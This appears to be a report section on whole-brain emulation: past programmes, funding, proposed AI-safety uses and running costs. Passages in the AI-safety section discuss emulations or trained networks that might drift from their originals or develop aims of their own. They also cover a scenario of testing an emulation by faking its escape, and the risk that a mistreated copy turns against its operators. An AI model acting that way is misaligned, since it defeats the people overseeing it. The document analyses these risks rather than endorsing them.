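### What earlier programmes promised and delivered

Five programmes account for much of the field's reputation. OpenWorm, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project set out to simulate nervous systems, while MICrONS and FlyWire set out to map them. The sums in the table are rounded and only roughly comparable.

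| Programme | Goal | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (from 2011) | A complete virtual worm | Mostly volunteers, plus about $120,000 from crowdfunding in 2014 | A body that crawls, and tools that later teams reused |
| Blue Brain (2005 to 2024) | Detailed models of rodent brains, and eventually a human one | About 20 million Swiss francs a year in the 2010s | A model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons |
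| Human Brain Project (2013 to 2023) | A simulation of the human brain | About €600 million | Brain atlases and shared computing services, but no such simulation |
| MICrONS (from 2016) | The wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and better machine learning | About $100 million | The cubic millimetre, with only a small part proofread |
| FlyWire (map published in 2024) | A proofread map of a whole fly brain | 33 person-years of proofreading, plus imaging and software | The map |

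A shortage of data held back OpenWorm, as it did every worm model. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's volunteers used values from other animals. In the version that Zanichelli's team describes, signals pass from the neurons to the muscles but none return from the senses, so the virtual worm cannot react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm later built on OpenWorm's models of cells and of the body, which is a respectable result for OpenWorm given how little money it had.

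Blue Brain had far more money but faced a similar gap, because nobody had a wiring map of any sizeable piece of cortex when it started. Its modellers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until synapse density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", which may differ from any real one.

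Blue Brain's model reproduced several laboratory experiments, but the modellers checked it partly against responses to whisker movements, which a different region of the brain mainly handles. The project was a serious achievement in combining scattered data about the cortex, but it was less useful as a step towards copying a particular brain, because the model was not based on one.

Henry Markram, founder of the Blue Brain Project, said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Commission later chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its direction and management. The project then changed its leaders and put more effort into atlases, data and computing. Many researchers use these products, but they are not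 the brain Markram described in 2009.

MICrONS came much closer to its target. The consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films, in 14 sessions over six days. It then imaged the same tissue and identified 523 million synapses. The resulting dataset pairs activity with wiring for a small piece of a mammal's brain. However, most of the reconstructed neurons still need proofreading, and there is little sign so far of the hoped-for improvement in machine learning.

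FlyWire met its target in full, helped by good timing. Another team had finished imaging the fly's brain by 2018 and needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace each neuron. At that speed, tracing 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 person-years. FlyWire began with a much better automatic tracing, so its proofreaders finished in 33 person-years.

### Did mapping projects do better?

In this record, mapping projects came closer to their goals than simulation projects did. FlyWire met its goals, and MICrONS met most of them. OpenWorm and the Human Brain Project missed their central goals, and Blue Brain fell far short of its founder's prediction. Cases outside the table show the same pattern. White's team completed its map of the worm after 15 years, and the male fly map, also complete, took about a decade. Among simulation projects, one group planned a comprehensive worm model in the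 late 1990s but never built it, and another worm project, Nemaload, lasted only from 2011 to 2013.

This is a small sample. People remember the Human Brain Project partly because it failed so publicly, and a mapping project that quietly ran out of money would be easier to overlook. The mapping and simulation projects also differed greatly in difficulty. FlyWire promised to finish processing existing images, while the Human Brain Project promised to simulate an organ whose wiring nobody had mapped. A simulation project with an aim as modest as FlyWire's might have succeeded. Shiu's team arguably ran one. They tested only whether a connectome could predict feeding and grooming, and they got a useful answer.

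Mappers could set more realistic targets than modellers because they knew roughly how many neurons remained and how long each would take. Modellers had no comparable way to estimate the remaining work, since nobody knew which details a model needed. A funder can therefore trust a schedule for a connectome more than one for an emulation, even when the same people offer both.

### A mixed grade for milestones

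Wiring maps alone would get a strong grade, because outsiders can inspect a finished map and a team that has mapped one fly can estimate well what the next will take. The programme as a whole gets a mixed grade because the milestones for models are less reliable. A team can improve its ZAPBench score without modelling any connections, and Eon was able to announce a whole-brain emulation when it had a simplified brain model attached to someone else's walking programs.

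The checks also get weaker as the animals get larger. Researchers may soon be able to compare a model of a zebrafish with recordings from most of its neurons. In a mouse they can record about 1% of the neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record them all. Yet they expect a mouse emulation to be the milestone that triggers massive investment in a human one. Funders could therefore make their largest decision based on a model that researchers can't check against recordings for about 99% of its neurons.

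## Money, people and organisations

Few funders have yet had to decide whether to pay for emulation. Most of the money that helps it comes from people who want to understand the brain or treat its diseases, so the field's budget looks tiny or enormous depending on whether one includes that money.

### A few hundred people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if everyone in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They say the numbers are hard to pinpoint, but even the larger one is small. Hamilton (2025) reported in *Young brain researchers ponder other careers amid federal funding cuts* that about 20,000 brain scientists were about to gather for a single conference in San Diego.

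The field is so small that the same people appear repeatedly. Philip Shiu built the fly model with his colleagues, co-wrote the 2025 survey and now works at Eon Systems. It must be hard to find reviewers who know the subject and have no stake in it, and a few departures could end a line of research.

There is no official total for spending on emulation. If each of the 500 people cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $100 million a year. Funders probably give much less than that specifically for emulation, because universities and ordinary neuroscience grants presumably pay many of these people. Even the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues relied on small backers, which it lists as Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and Schons's own company, MxSchons GmbH. Eon, a startup, works on emulation itself, but it is unclear how much money it has.

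Neuroscience in general receives far more money. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) calculates that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent $10.5 billion on neuroscience-related projects in 2024, up from $4.2 billion in 2008. Much of this pays for research on diseases and treatments that does nothing for emulation. The BRAIN Initiative, a single NIH programme for brain research tools, received $680 million in 2023, so an online forum's estimate of $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide is almost certainly too low.

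### The BRAIN Initiative's unsteady budget

The US government launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to develop better ways to map, record and control brain circuits. Emulation needs most of the same tools, so the initiative's budget is a fair guide to the amount of public money that indirectly supports emulation.

The money has come from a base budget, which Congress votes on every year, and from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set extra payments in advance for each year until 2026. The table combines figures from NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* with the 2026 budget reported by the Society for Neuroscience (2026). Each US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

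| Fiscal year | Base budget | Cures Act payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | $234 million | None | $234 million |

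The changes in the Cures Act payments were predictable because Congress had set the amounts years earlier. Congress did more damage in 2023 by halving the base budget in a year when the payment was unusually large. It did not restore the base when the payments shrank.

For 2027, 150 organizations have asked Congress for $468 million for the BRAIN Initiative, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. They may not get an answer soon, because Congress has frozen federal spending at last year's levels until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The House has proposed raising NIH's total budget slightly, to $47.3 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), but that total does not determine the BRAIN Initiative's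 share. If Congress neither raises the initiative's base funding nor replaces the Cures Act money, the initiative will have about a third of what it had in 2023.

The part of the initiative closest to emulation is BRAIN CONNECTS, a planned ten-year programme to develop methods for mapping the wiring of whole brains. Schons says it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse brain map by 2033.

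In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants that had provided over $4 million. The two teams planned to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the volume anyone had studied at that resolution, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The administration was punishing Harvard, which led both teams, for what it called a failure to confront discrimination and antisemitism on campus. Researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google also worked on the project, so the cancellations disrupted work beyond Harvard. Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of lost grants until June 2026, and the researchers looked into moving their grant elsewhere.

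In May 2026, NIH invited new proposals under *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, which offers about $10 million in the first year for three to six tool-development projects, each lasting up to three years. Even on Schons's most optimistic estimate, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about ten times that amount.

### Focused research organizations

Zanichelli and colleagues think emulation has outgrown the usual ways of organizing research. They want specialized startups and focused research organizations to take on the large engineering projects, with reliable long-term funding for staff and development.

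A focused research organization is a team, usually non-profit, that sets out to build one tool or dataset for other scientists and then closes or turns into something else. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* gives a typical budget of $50–100 million and lifespan of five to seven years, with specific milestones agreed at the start.

Doctoral students need publishable results of their own within a few years, and universities don't award doctorates for cutting thousands of tissue slices to a consistent standard. A company can hire people for that kind of work, but it needs something to sell, and a wiring map that everyone can use for free is hard to sell. Emulation also has many steps that depend on each other, so putting the people who preserve the tissue in the same building as those who trace the neurons should help. When they work in different laboratories, the people tracing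 neurons may not find out that the tissue was poorly preserved until a year later.

E11 Bio, which developed the PRISM barcodes, was one of the first focused research organizations. Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* lists E11's donors as Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation. Convergent, a non-profit that sets up such organizations, has invested $400 million in about a dozen of them, an average of about $33 million each. E11 may have less than that. Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio*, a profile on an events website, puts its staff at 11 to 20.

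Five years after its founding, E11 Bio has a promising method and a small demonstration. Its *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes a reconstruction of 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, with only some of the neurons traced. This is respectable for a team of this size, but it does not yet show that focused research organisations do better than the alternatives.

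Older arrangements have also worked. A consortium of laboratories produced FlyWire. A partnership between Harvard, Janelia and Google produced the zebrafish dataset, the best matched dataset for a whole brain, which Schons says succeeded after hundreds of attempts. Few partnerships have members rich enough to fund that many failed attempts, and this may be the best argument for giving a new organisation a large budget at the start.

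Focused research organizations are better suited to the parts of emulation that a team can schedule, such as scanning ten fish brains in six years, than to those it can't, such as discovering the rules of plasticity. Even on optimistic assumptions, a human emulation would take several times longer than such an organization normally lasts.

### Schons's three budgets

Schons has proposed budgets for three stages: an animal with fewer than a million neurons, a mouse and a human. Each budget assumes the previous stage has succeeded. The table spreads his totals over 5, 10 and 15 years and uses $30 billion for "tens of billions". The durations and the $30 billion are illustrative assumptions, not his figures.

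| Target | Schons's estimate | Cost per year | Cost per year if the total is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| First mouse | About $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| First human | Tens of billions | $2 billion | $20 billion |

The final column is included because Schons says his mouse and human estimates could "easily" be too low by a factor of ten. He also allows ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which would spread the cost over more time but not reduce it. His essay gives no such range for the smallest animals, although the summary of the 2025 project puts the cost of that stage in the low hundreds of millions.

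The first stage would cost $20 million a year, less than 5% of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget, and its $100 million total is within the usual range for one focused research organization. Schons would spend the money on a production line that records and scans several fly or fish brains, with molecular labels and some work on plasticity. The zebrafish dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019. At that price, $100 million would buy fewer than ten such datasets and leave nothing for the modellers, so his budget is enough only if later datasets are much cheaper, as he expects.

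A mouse project would take over 40% of the BRAIN Initiative's current base budget for ten years. With a tenfold overrun, it would cost more per year than the initiative has ever received in a year. The Human Brain Project is a precedent for spending on this scale, as the European Commission planned to put about a billion euros into it. But funders who remember how that project turned out may want to see convincing results in fish before they fund work on a mouse.

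The cost estimate for a human emulation is too vague to plan with. It runs from $2 billion a year, about a fifth of what NIH spent on neuroscience in 2024, to $20 billion a year, nearly twice that spending. The higher figure is plausible because Schons's separate estimate for a first human wiring map alone is about $100 billion. His emulation budget also covers only a generic emulation, not one of a particular person.

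### Would medical funders pay for a human emulation?

Advocates of emulation have good reasons to welcome money from medical and scientific funders. A member of Congress can vote for a map of the mouse brain's wiring without an opinion on uploading. Patients' groups will lobby for brain research year after year, and few people would do the same for emulation. If emulation turned out to be impossible, the maps and microscopes would still be useful, so funders would risk less. Even one per cent of NIH's neuroscience spending, about $105 million a year, is probably more than the whole emulation field spends.

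These funders may stop once they have what they want. NIH's 2026 call for proposals is an early sign of this. It asks for methods that can trace synaptic connections between individual cells in mice, but only connections between brain regions in humans and other primates. That is reasonable for an agency that wants to treat brain disorders, but a map of connections between regions is far from enough to emulate a person.

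In the same call, NIH excludes methods that can't be applied to mammals, and it allows other species only for testing methods that should work more widely. A project to find out which details a fly emulation needs would probably have to find funding elsewhere. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers should do this kind of work before they try to emulate a mouse brain.

Emulation is also not among the BRAIN Initiative's four priorities for the next decade. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists these as connecting the initiative's databases, treating faulty circuits, studying the human brain, and linking neuroscience with AI. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard neurobiologist, doubts that the United States will achieve even these goals in ten years if its politics stay as they are.

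Many neuroscientists would not choose a giant mapping project either. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million microscope images behind FlyWire. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he now wants to run many smaller projects for biologists who lack access to such microscopes, rather than find another "Mount Everest" to map. Most neuroscientists surveyed by The Transmitter wanted a balance between big teams and small laboratories.

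One reply is that doctors will eventually want a human emulation. Mice are poor models of many human brain disorders, especially psychiatric ones, and even a perfect mouse emulation would have the same limitation. This is a good point, but doctors might settle for something much cheaper.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford's new Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are paying for it, with more money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

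The recordings will come from powerful MRI scanners, which locate activity to within about a millimetre, and from sensors worn on the head, which detect the brain's magnetic fields and time activity to within about a millisecond. Each cubic millimetre scanned contains about 70,000 neurons on average. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) suggests that a model trained on both kinds of recording, and on people's behaviour, could become more detailed than the recordings, but the researchers have yet to show this. Even if they succeed, the result will be a simulation and not an emulation, because the project does not include a synapse-level wiring map.

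Such a model could still be very useful in a hospital, and it could be built from living patients. Scanning a brain for emulation destroys the brain, so a doctor could not use the scan to choose that person's treatment. Medical funders might therefore pay for a generic human emulation as a research tool, but they have almost no reason to pay for an emulation of a particular patient.

So medicine alone is unlikely to lead to an emulation of an individual human. People who want one might do better to let public agencies pay for mouse wiring maps and spend their own money on what those agencies neglect, such as matched datasets from flies and fish, benchmarks, and experiments on plasticity. Schons thinks a series of studies could show what data researchers need to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, a subject he finds "surprisingly underexplored". He puts the cost at tens of millions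 of dollars, which a single wealthy donor could pay.

### A mixed grade for funding

Funding gets a mixed grade. Public agencies and private donors pay for much of the scanning and recording that emulation needs, but the money is unstable, and no funder appears to have committed the $100 million or more that a validated fly or fish emulation would need. The grade would be weak if it counted only money given specifically for emulation.

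This is also the easiest of the four grades to raise. One commitment of $100 million to $300 million over several years would probably cover the next milestone, and a second funder sharing the cost would make the grade strong. Mouse and human emulations would remain unfunded, but funders could judge much better whether to pay for them after seeing a working fly or fish emulation.

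## How a human emulation would be used for AI safety, and what it would cost to run

Suppose researchers had the money and the science to run a faithful emulation of a particular person. Whether this made AI safer would depend on how they used the emulation and what it cost to run, since an emulation that costs far more than a salary has to offer something a living employee can't.

### Copied researchers

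The best-known plan is to emulate trusted researchers, copy them, and have the copies work out how to make advanced AI safe. Salamon made the case for it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Salamon expects the world to go on from emulation to AGI, since if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She thinks AGI developed this way would probably be safer.

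Salamon's main argument is that emulations could give the leader in a race to build AGI enough time to be careful. Suppose several countries are racing and one is four years ahead, as the United States was, by her account, in building the atomic bomb. The leader may skip safety work to protect its lead. But if it could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, four years would give them 4,000 years of working time.

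Emulated researchers would also be easier to manage. An employer could save a copy of an emulation at its most productive and return to that copy whenever the emulation got tired. The employer could test the same emulation in the same situation many times before trusting it with a sensitive job. A fast emulation would also have more time to keep track of an experimental AI program, because other computers would seem slow to it.

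This plan needs an emulation of a particular person that keeps that person's expertise and judgement through months or years of new learning. It also needs great speed, because at five times human speed, the limit in one estimate discussed below, the four-year lead would give the researchers only 20 years of working time.

The plan also assumes that someone deserves this much trust. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, point out that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that a straightforward copy of a brain would reproduce these faults. They don't think picking an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, avoids the problem. Salamon acknowledged the downside of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. Most people build a record of good conduct among equals who could punish them, so it is weak evidence of how they would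 behave as a thousand fast copies inside an AI laboratory.

### Would a copy keep its original's goals?

A trustworthy person would be a poor choice to emulate if the copy wanted something different. Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, thinks this is unlikely. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original if the people running it were basically competent. For example, it would want the original to survive and would try to remove dangers to them. He also thinks near-perfect agreement between copy and original is possible for some people, but not for everyone.

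His evidence that a copy would be loyal to its original is mostly introspection. He imagines being the copy and concludes that he would not scheme against himself. He has never seen a solid argument to the contrary, so he doesn't defend the claim further. It is a reasonable first guess, because a good copy would start with the original's goals. But the claim is only about loyalty to one person, and a tyrant's copy could be loyal to the tyrant and still be dangerous to everyone else.

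The claim also fits badly with the plan to copy researchers. Wyeth accepts that a copy might rebel if its original forced it to work constantly for no reward, and a laboratory that ran copied researchers around the clock would be doing something similar. He also expects a copy to drift from its original unless it keeps studying that person, which it couldn't do after a destructive scan.

It is harder to say what "basically competent" requires. Drugs show how much a small chemical change can affect the mind. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and some antidepressants alter emotional responses. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might resemble a person permanently on such a drug. It could recognize its friends and talk fluently about its work, yet learn more slowly or judge risks differently. In an emulation whose job is to decide whether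 an AI is safe, a slight change in judgement could be more dangerous than an obvious fault, which testers would catch.

### From an emulation to a superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to improve one faithful emulation, step by step, until it becomes a superintelligence with human motives. Engineers could keep an unchanged copy and use it to check whether the improved copy's values had shifted.

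Salamon notes that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and people could do the same with emulations. If a variation worked, they could copy it to every available computer at once. But she compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that any change may break something unrelated. She warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast".

This use needs the highest fidelity, because an error that hardly matters in the first version could grow with each improvement. The unchanged copy may also be a weak safeguard, because it would have to judge a mind cleverer than itself, the same difficulty people face with advanced AI.

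Wyeth thinks an emulation could safely grow in some ways, such as by writing its own software tools, as long as it understood why they worked. A person can likewise use a calculator without wanting different things afterwards. He doubts that tools alone would let an emulation keep up with AI systems built by other methods, because he guesses that human brains are inefficient and poor at improving themselves. The emulation would eventually have to change how it reasons, and he thinks this would be very hard to do safely. If the world paused more dangerous AI research, emulations would have longer to work out how.

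### A specimen of human values

The most modest plan is to study an emulation to learn about human values, then use the results to train or test AI systems. The emulation wouldn't have to do useful work or hold any power, and a few copies might be enough.

Scientists could also do experiments that are impossible with living people. They could ask an emulated person a moral question, restore them to the moment before they heard it, and ask again with one fact changed. Any difference between the answers would come from that fact or from random noise, not from memory of the first conversation.

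For quick judgements like these, the emulation might need to be accurate for only a few minutes. Predicting what a person would believe after ten years of reflection would also require accurate plasticity rules, and no one could check the answer.

Studying an emulation as a specimen may not teach scientists much that they can't learn in other ways. They can already interview people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. The alignment problem is mostly that training may fail to make an AI act on such knowledge, and an emulation would not fix that. A single emulation would also show the values of only one person. Wyeth rejects the idea of shared "human values" and thinks that only alignment with a particular person makes sense. If he is right, studying an emulation would teach an AI to serve the person who was scanned.

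### Approximations from brain data

Some researchers hope to get part of the benefit without a full emulation. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that makes grants for emulation research, brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss how brain research could help align AGI. Besides high-fidelity emulation, they considered cheaper low-fidelity models, AI systems with built-in models of empathy and other social abilities, and brain-computer interfaces. According to the institute's summary, the interfaces are expensive, slow and risky as a route to alignment.

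One low-fidelity approach is to train a neural network on recordings of an animal's or a person's brain activity and behaviour, then give it a virtual body. Mineault's team calls the result an embodied digital twin. They argue that only a small share of possible intelligent systems would behave safely, and that brain data might steer training towards the safe ones. But the methods closely resemble those used for language models, and the team admits that the safety benefit depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate.

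Another approach is to adjust an existing AI system using brain data. Developers already train AI on people's choices, and brain activity might show how people reached those choices, which the choices alone don't reveal. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted speech models to match brain scans of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognizing speech and at other tasks that depend on meaning. Another group tried something similar with scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, possibly because it had too little data. Nobody has yet clearly shown that brain data improves an AI system in a way that matters directly for safety.

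Decoding brain data also yields less information than speech, which conveys about 39 bits a second. Mineault's team found that the best methods for reading text or speech from the brain extracted about 7 bits a second from MRI scans and 13 from implanted electrodes. At 7 bits a second, 100 hours in a scanner would yield about 300 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel. These rates measure what software can decode, so the signals may contain more. Still, asking people what they think is usually cheaper, unless they can't or won't explain it.

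Wyeth proposes training a network from scratch to predict one person's actions, guided by recordings from that person's brain. If the recordings were up to date, the network could read off a choice the person had already made. Trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to learn how the person decides.

All these approaches need less fidelity than an emulation, but they give up the main reason to trust one. A network that predicts someone's actions, like the language model trained on a diary, may fail in a new situation. Wyeth takes this risk seriously because predicting someone can be harder than being them, so training might produce something cleverer than the person, with aims of its own. He hopes a better theory of how neural networks generalize will solve the problem, but no such theory exists yet.

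### What people would owe the copies

An emulation that is enough like a person to share human values may also deserve moral protection. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that this would make it very hard to align an emulation without wronging it. They think a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own.

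In one story, a company creates an emulation called Emma in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The first versions are incoherent, and the company deletes many of them. Once Emma can think clearly, the company tests her by making her believe she has escaped. If she behaves badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals stay stable, and uses fear to discourage unwanted thoughts. Finally, it sells copies of her as unpaid workers.

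Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story:

- creating Emma purely for use
- destroying earlier versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political say

They don't claim that all ten are unavoidable, only that the usual safety methods could easily lead to each of them.

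Bradley and Saad argue that even if Emma's life is good on balance, that doesn't excuse the company for wronging her, just as getting a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her. A pleasant life for one copy also can't compensate another copy that the company deleted. If every company defends itself by saying that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse, together they create the race that they use as an excuse. Emma's consent wouldn't justify her treatment either, because she can't consent to the process that makes her able to consent, and she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her.

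Emma's story differs importantly from Salamon's plan. A single volunteer could agree to the work before the scan, and an accurate copy would start out as a coherent adult with settled values, which would avoid much of the brainwashing and many of the failed early versions. But the copy might change its mind. Its employers would then have to let it refuse, losing some of the control that makes emulations attractive, or restore an earlier version that was still willing, destroying someone for refusing. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing and resetting.

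There is a practical danger too, since mistreatment would give a copy a motive to turn against the people running it.

### Why memory sets the size of the computer

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends on how much biological detail it includes. A single graphics chip can run an insect-sized nervous system made of simple neurons. Mineault's team reports that models with 30,000 to 50,000 highly detailed neurons take about 500 core-hours to simulate one second, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. At that rate, simulating one second of a human brain would take about 900 million core-hours. Even with a hundredfold improvement, which the team considers possible, running in real time would require about 30 billion cores.

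The estimate below uses a model of intermediate detail from Zanichelli and colleagues, in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The starting figures come from their project's data. The later steps, from the savings in computing to the number of chips and the price, are rough estimates that one author made with an AI system's help. Nobody has tested them on a model of this size.

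Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The model updates everything 10,000 times a second. This takes 3.45 million FLOP a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, can do about 67 trillion FLOP a second on this kind of work, so the arithmetic would require about 200,000 of them running at full speed. H100s are much faster at multiplying the large, regular tables of numbers in AI models, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for that to help.

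Most of this arithmetic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, and little happens at a synapse between spikes. A program can update each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 FLOP per spike. At one spike a second, it cuts the arithmetic for synapses 800-fold. The neurons still need regular updates and the chips still have to exchange spikes, so the whole program might run only 10 to 50 times faster.

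However, the computer still has to store every synapse. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the data for each one, from 16 bytes to 32, which brings the total to about 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Less precise numbers could reduce this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so

3.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 44,000 chips.

The table shows how many H100s each requirement would take at human speed.

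| Requirement | Updating every synapse at every step, without long-term plasticity | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, with long-term plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Storing the synapses | 34,000 | 44,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |

With the better program, the size of the computer depends on storage and hardly at all on arithmetic. Zanichelli's team also concludes that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

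The AI-assisted estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central figure of 20,000. At $2 an hour per chip, the central figure would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous running. Only the top of the range allows for keeping all the synapses. The central figure depends on deleting enough weak synapses to shrink the data from 3.5 petabytes to 2, and the lowest depends on shrinking it to 1. Deleting them might do no harm, but nobody has shown this in a detailed brain model, and it could erase memories. For a copy that has to keep a particular person's memories, the cost at the top of the range, $80,000 an hour, is the safer figure.

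### How fast an emulation could think

At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to compute each step and exchange spikes. If 20,000 chips split the brain's neurons evenly, each handles 4.3 million, and the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds per step. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per step, less than the arithmetic alone takes on this hardware. At five times human speed, they would have 20 microseconds, leaving about 9 for exchanging spikes and everything else. The AI-assisted estimate therefore puts the limit near five times human speed.

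Its own figures suggest that even this is optimistic. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the computer must read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If neurons fire once a second on average, that is 11 petabytes a second for the whole brain, or 54 at five times human speed. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most 60 petabytes a second, and they usually reach only 10% to 30% of that when the data is scattered. Deleting weak synapses would help, but 20,000 chips would more plausibly run an emulation at between half and three times human speed.

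The largest simulations so far have run much slower than real time. The Digital Twin Brain, a platform built at Fudan University in Shanghai, is the closest in size to a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. It was 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired about 30 times a second. If this trend holds down to one spike a second, the simulation would still be about 50 times slower than real time.

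The Fudan model was also much simpler than the one in the cost estimate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the model's time step as one millisecond, ten times as long as the estimate's. Each chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the whole machine had less than 5 bytes per synapse. Twenty thousand H100s could move data about four times as fast as the Fudan machine, but they would have to handle more than three times as many synapses and ten times as many steps per simulated second. Real-time emulation therefore depends on much better software as well as newer chips.

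In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons were more detailed than Fudan's, and the simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time. Neither team had a complete wiring map to copy.

### Compared with a salary and with AI

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. An hour's work by an emulation running at human speed would cost $40,000, or 200 times as much. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the same work would cost $8,000, still 40 times what the professional costs.

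An emulation might still be worth the money if only one person in the world could do the job, or if secrecy or speed mattered more than cost. Neither case would justify running large numbers of copied researchers. A thousand copies would cost $350 billion a year and occupy 20 million H100s. According to one forecast, the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents of AI computing by the end of 2026, so the copies would use half of it.

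The cost gap is even wider when an emulation is compared with an AI model. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. A 2,000-word memo takes an AI model about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which cost a few cents at $10 to $30 per million. Even if the model used a hundred times as many tokens on reasoning, the memo would cost less than $10. An emulated expert who spent three hours on the same memo would cost $120,000.

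These AI comparisons are also rough estimates made with an AI system's help, and they don't account for quality or trust. Trust is part of the case for emulation, because cheap labour is no use for checking AI systems if nobody trusts it. But a laboratory can get trusted human judgement from living people, who are far cheaper than emulations and whose memories and learning rules don't need to be reconstructed.

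High costs have the benefit of limiting abuse. Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in one stage of her training. At $40,000 an hour, this would cost $3.5 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year, so abuse on that scale would be impossible at today's prices.

### Cheaper hardware and distillation

The cost of running an emulation would have to fall 200-fold to match a $200 hourly wage. If the price of fast memory halved every two years, this would take about 15 years. Chips designed for brain models could speed this up, and Zanichelli's team recommends developing computers that overcome the limits on memory and communication. But general hardware improvements would make AI cheaper too, so they would help emulations compete with people more than with AI.

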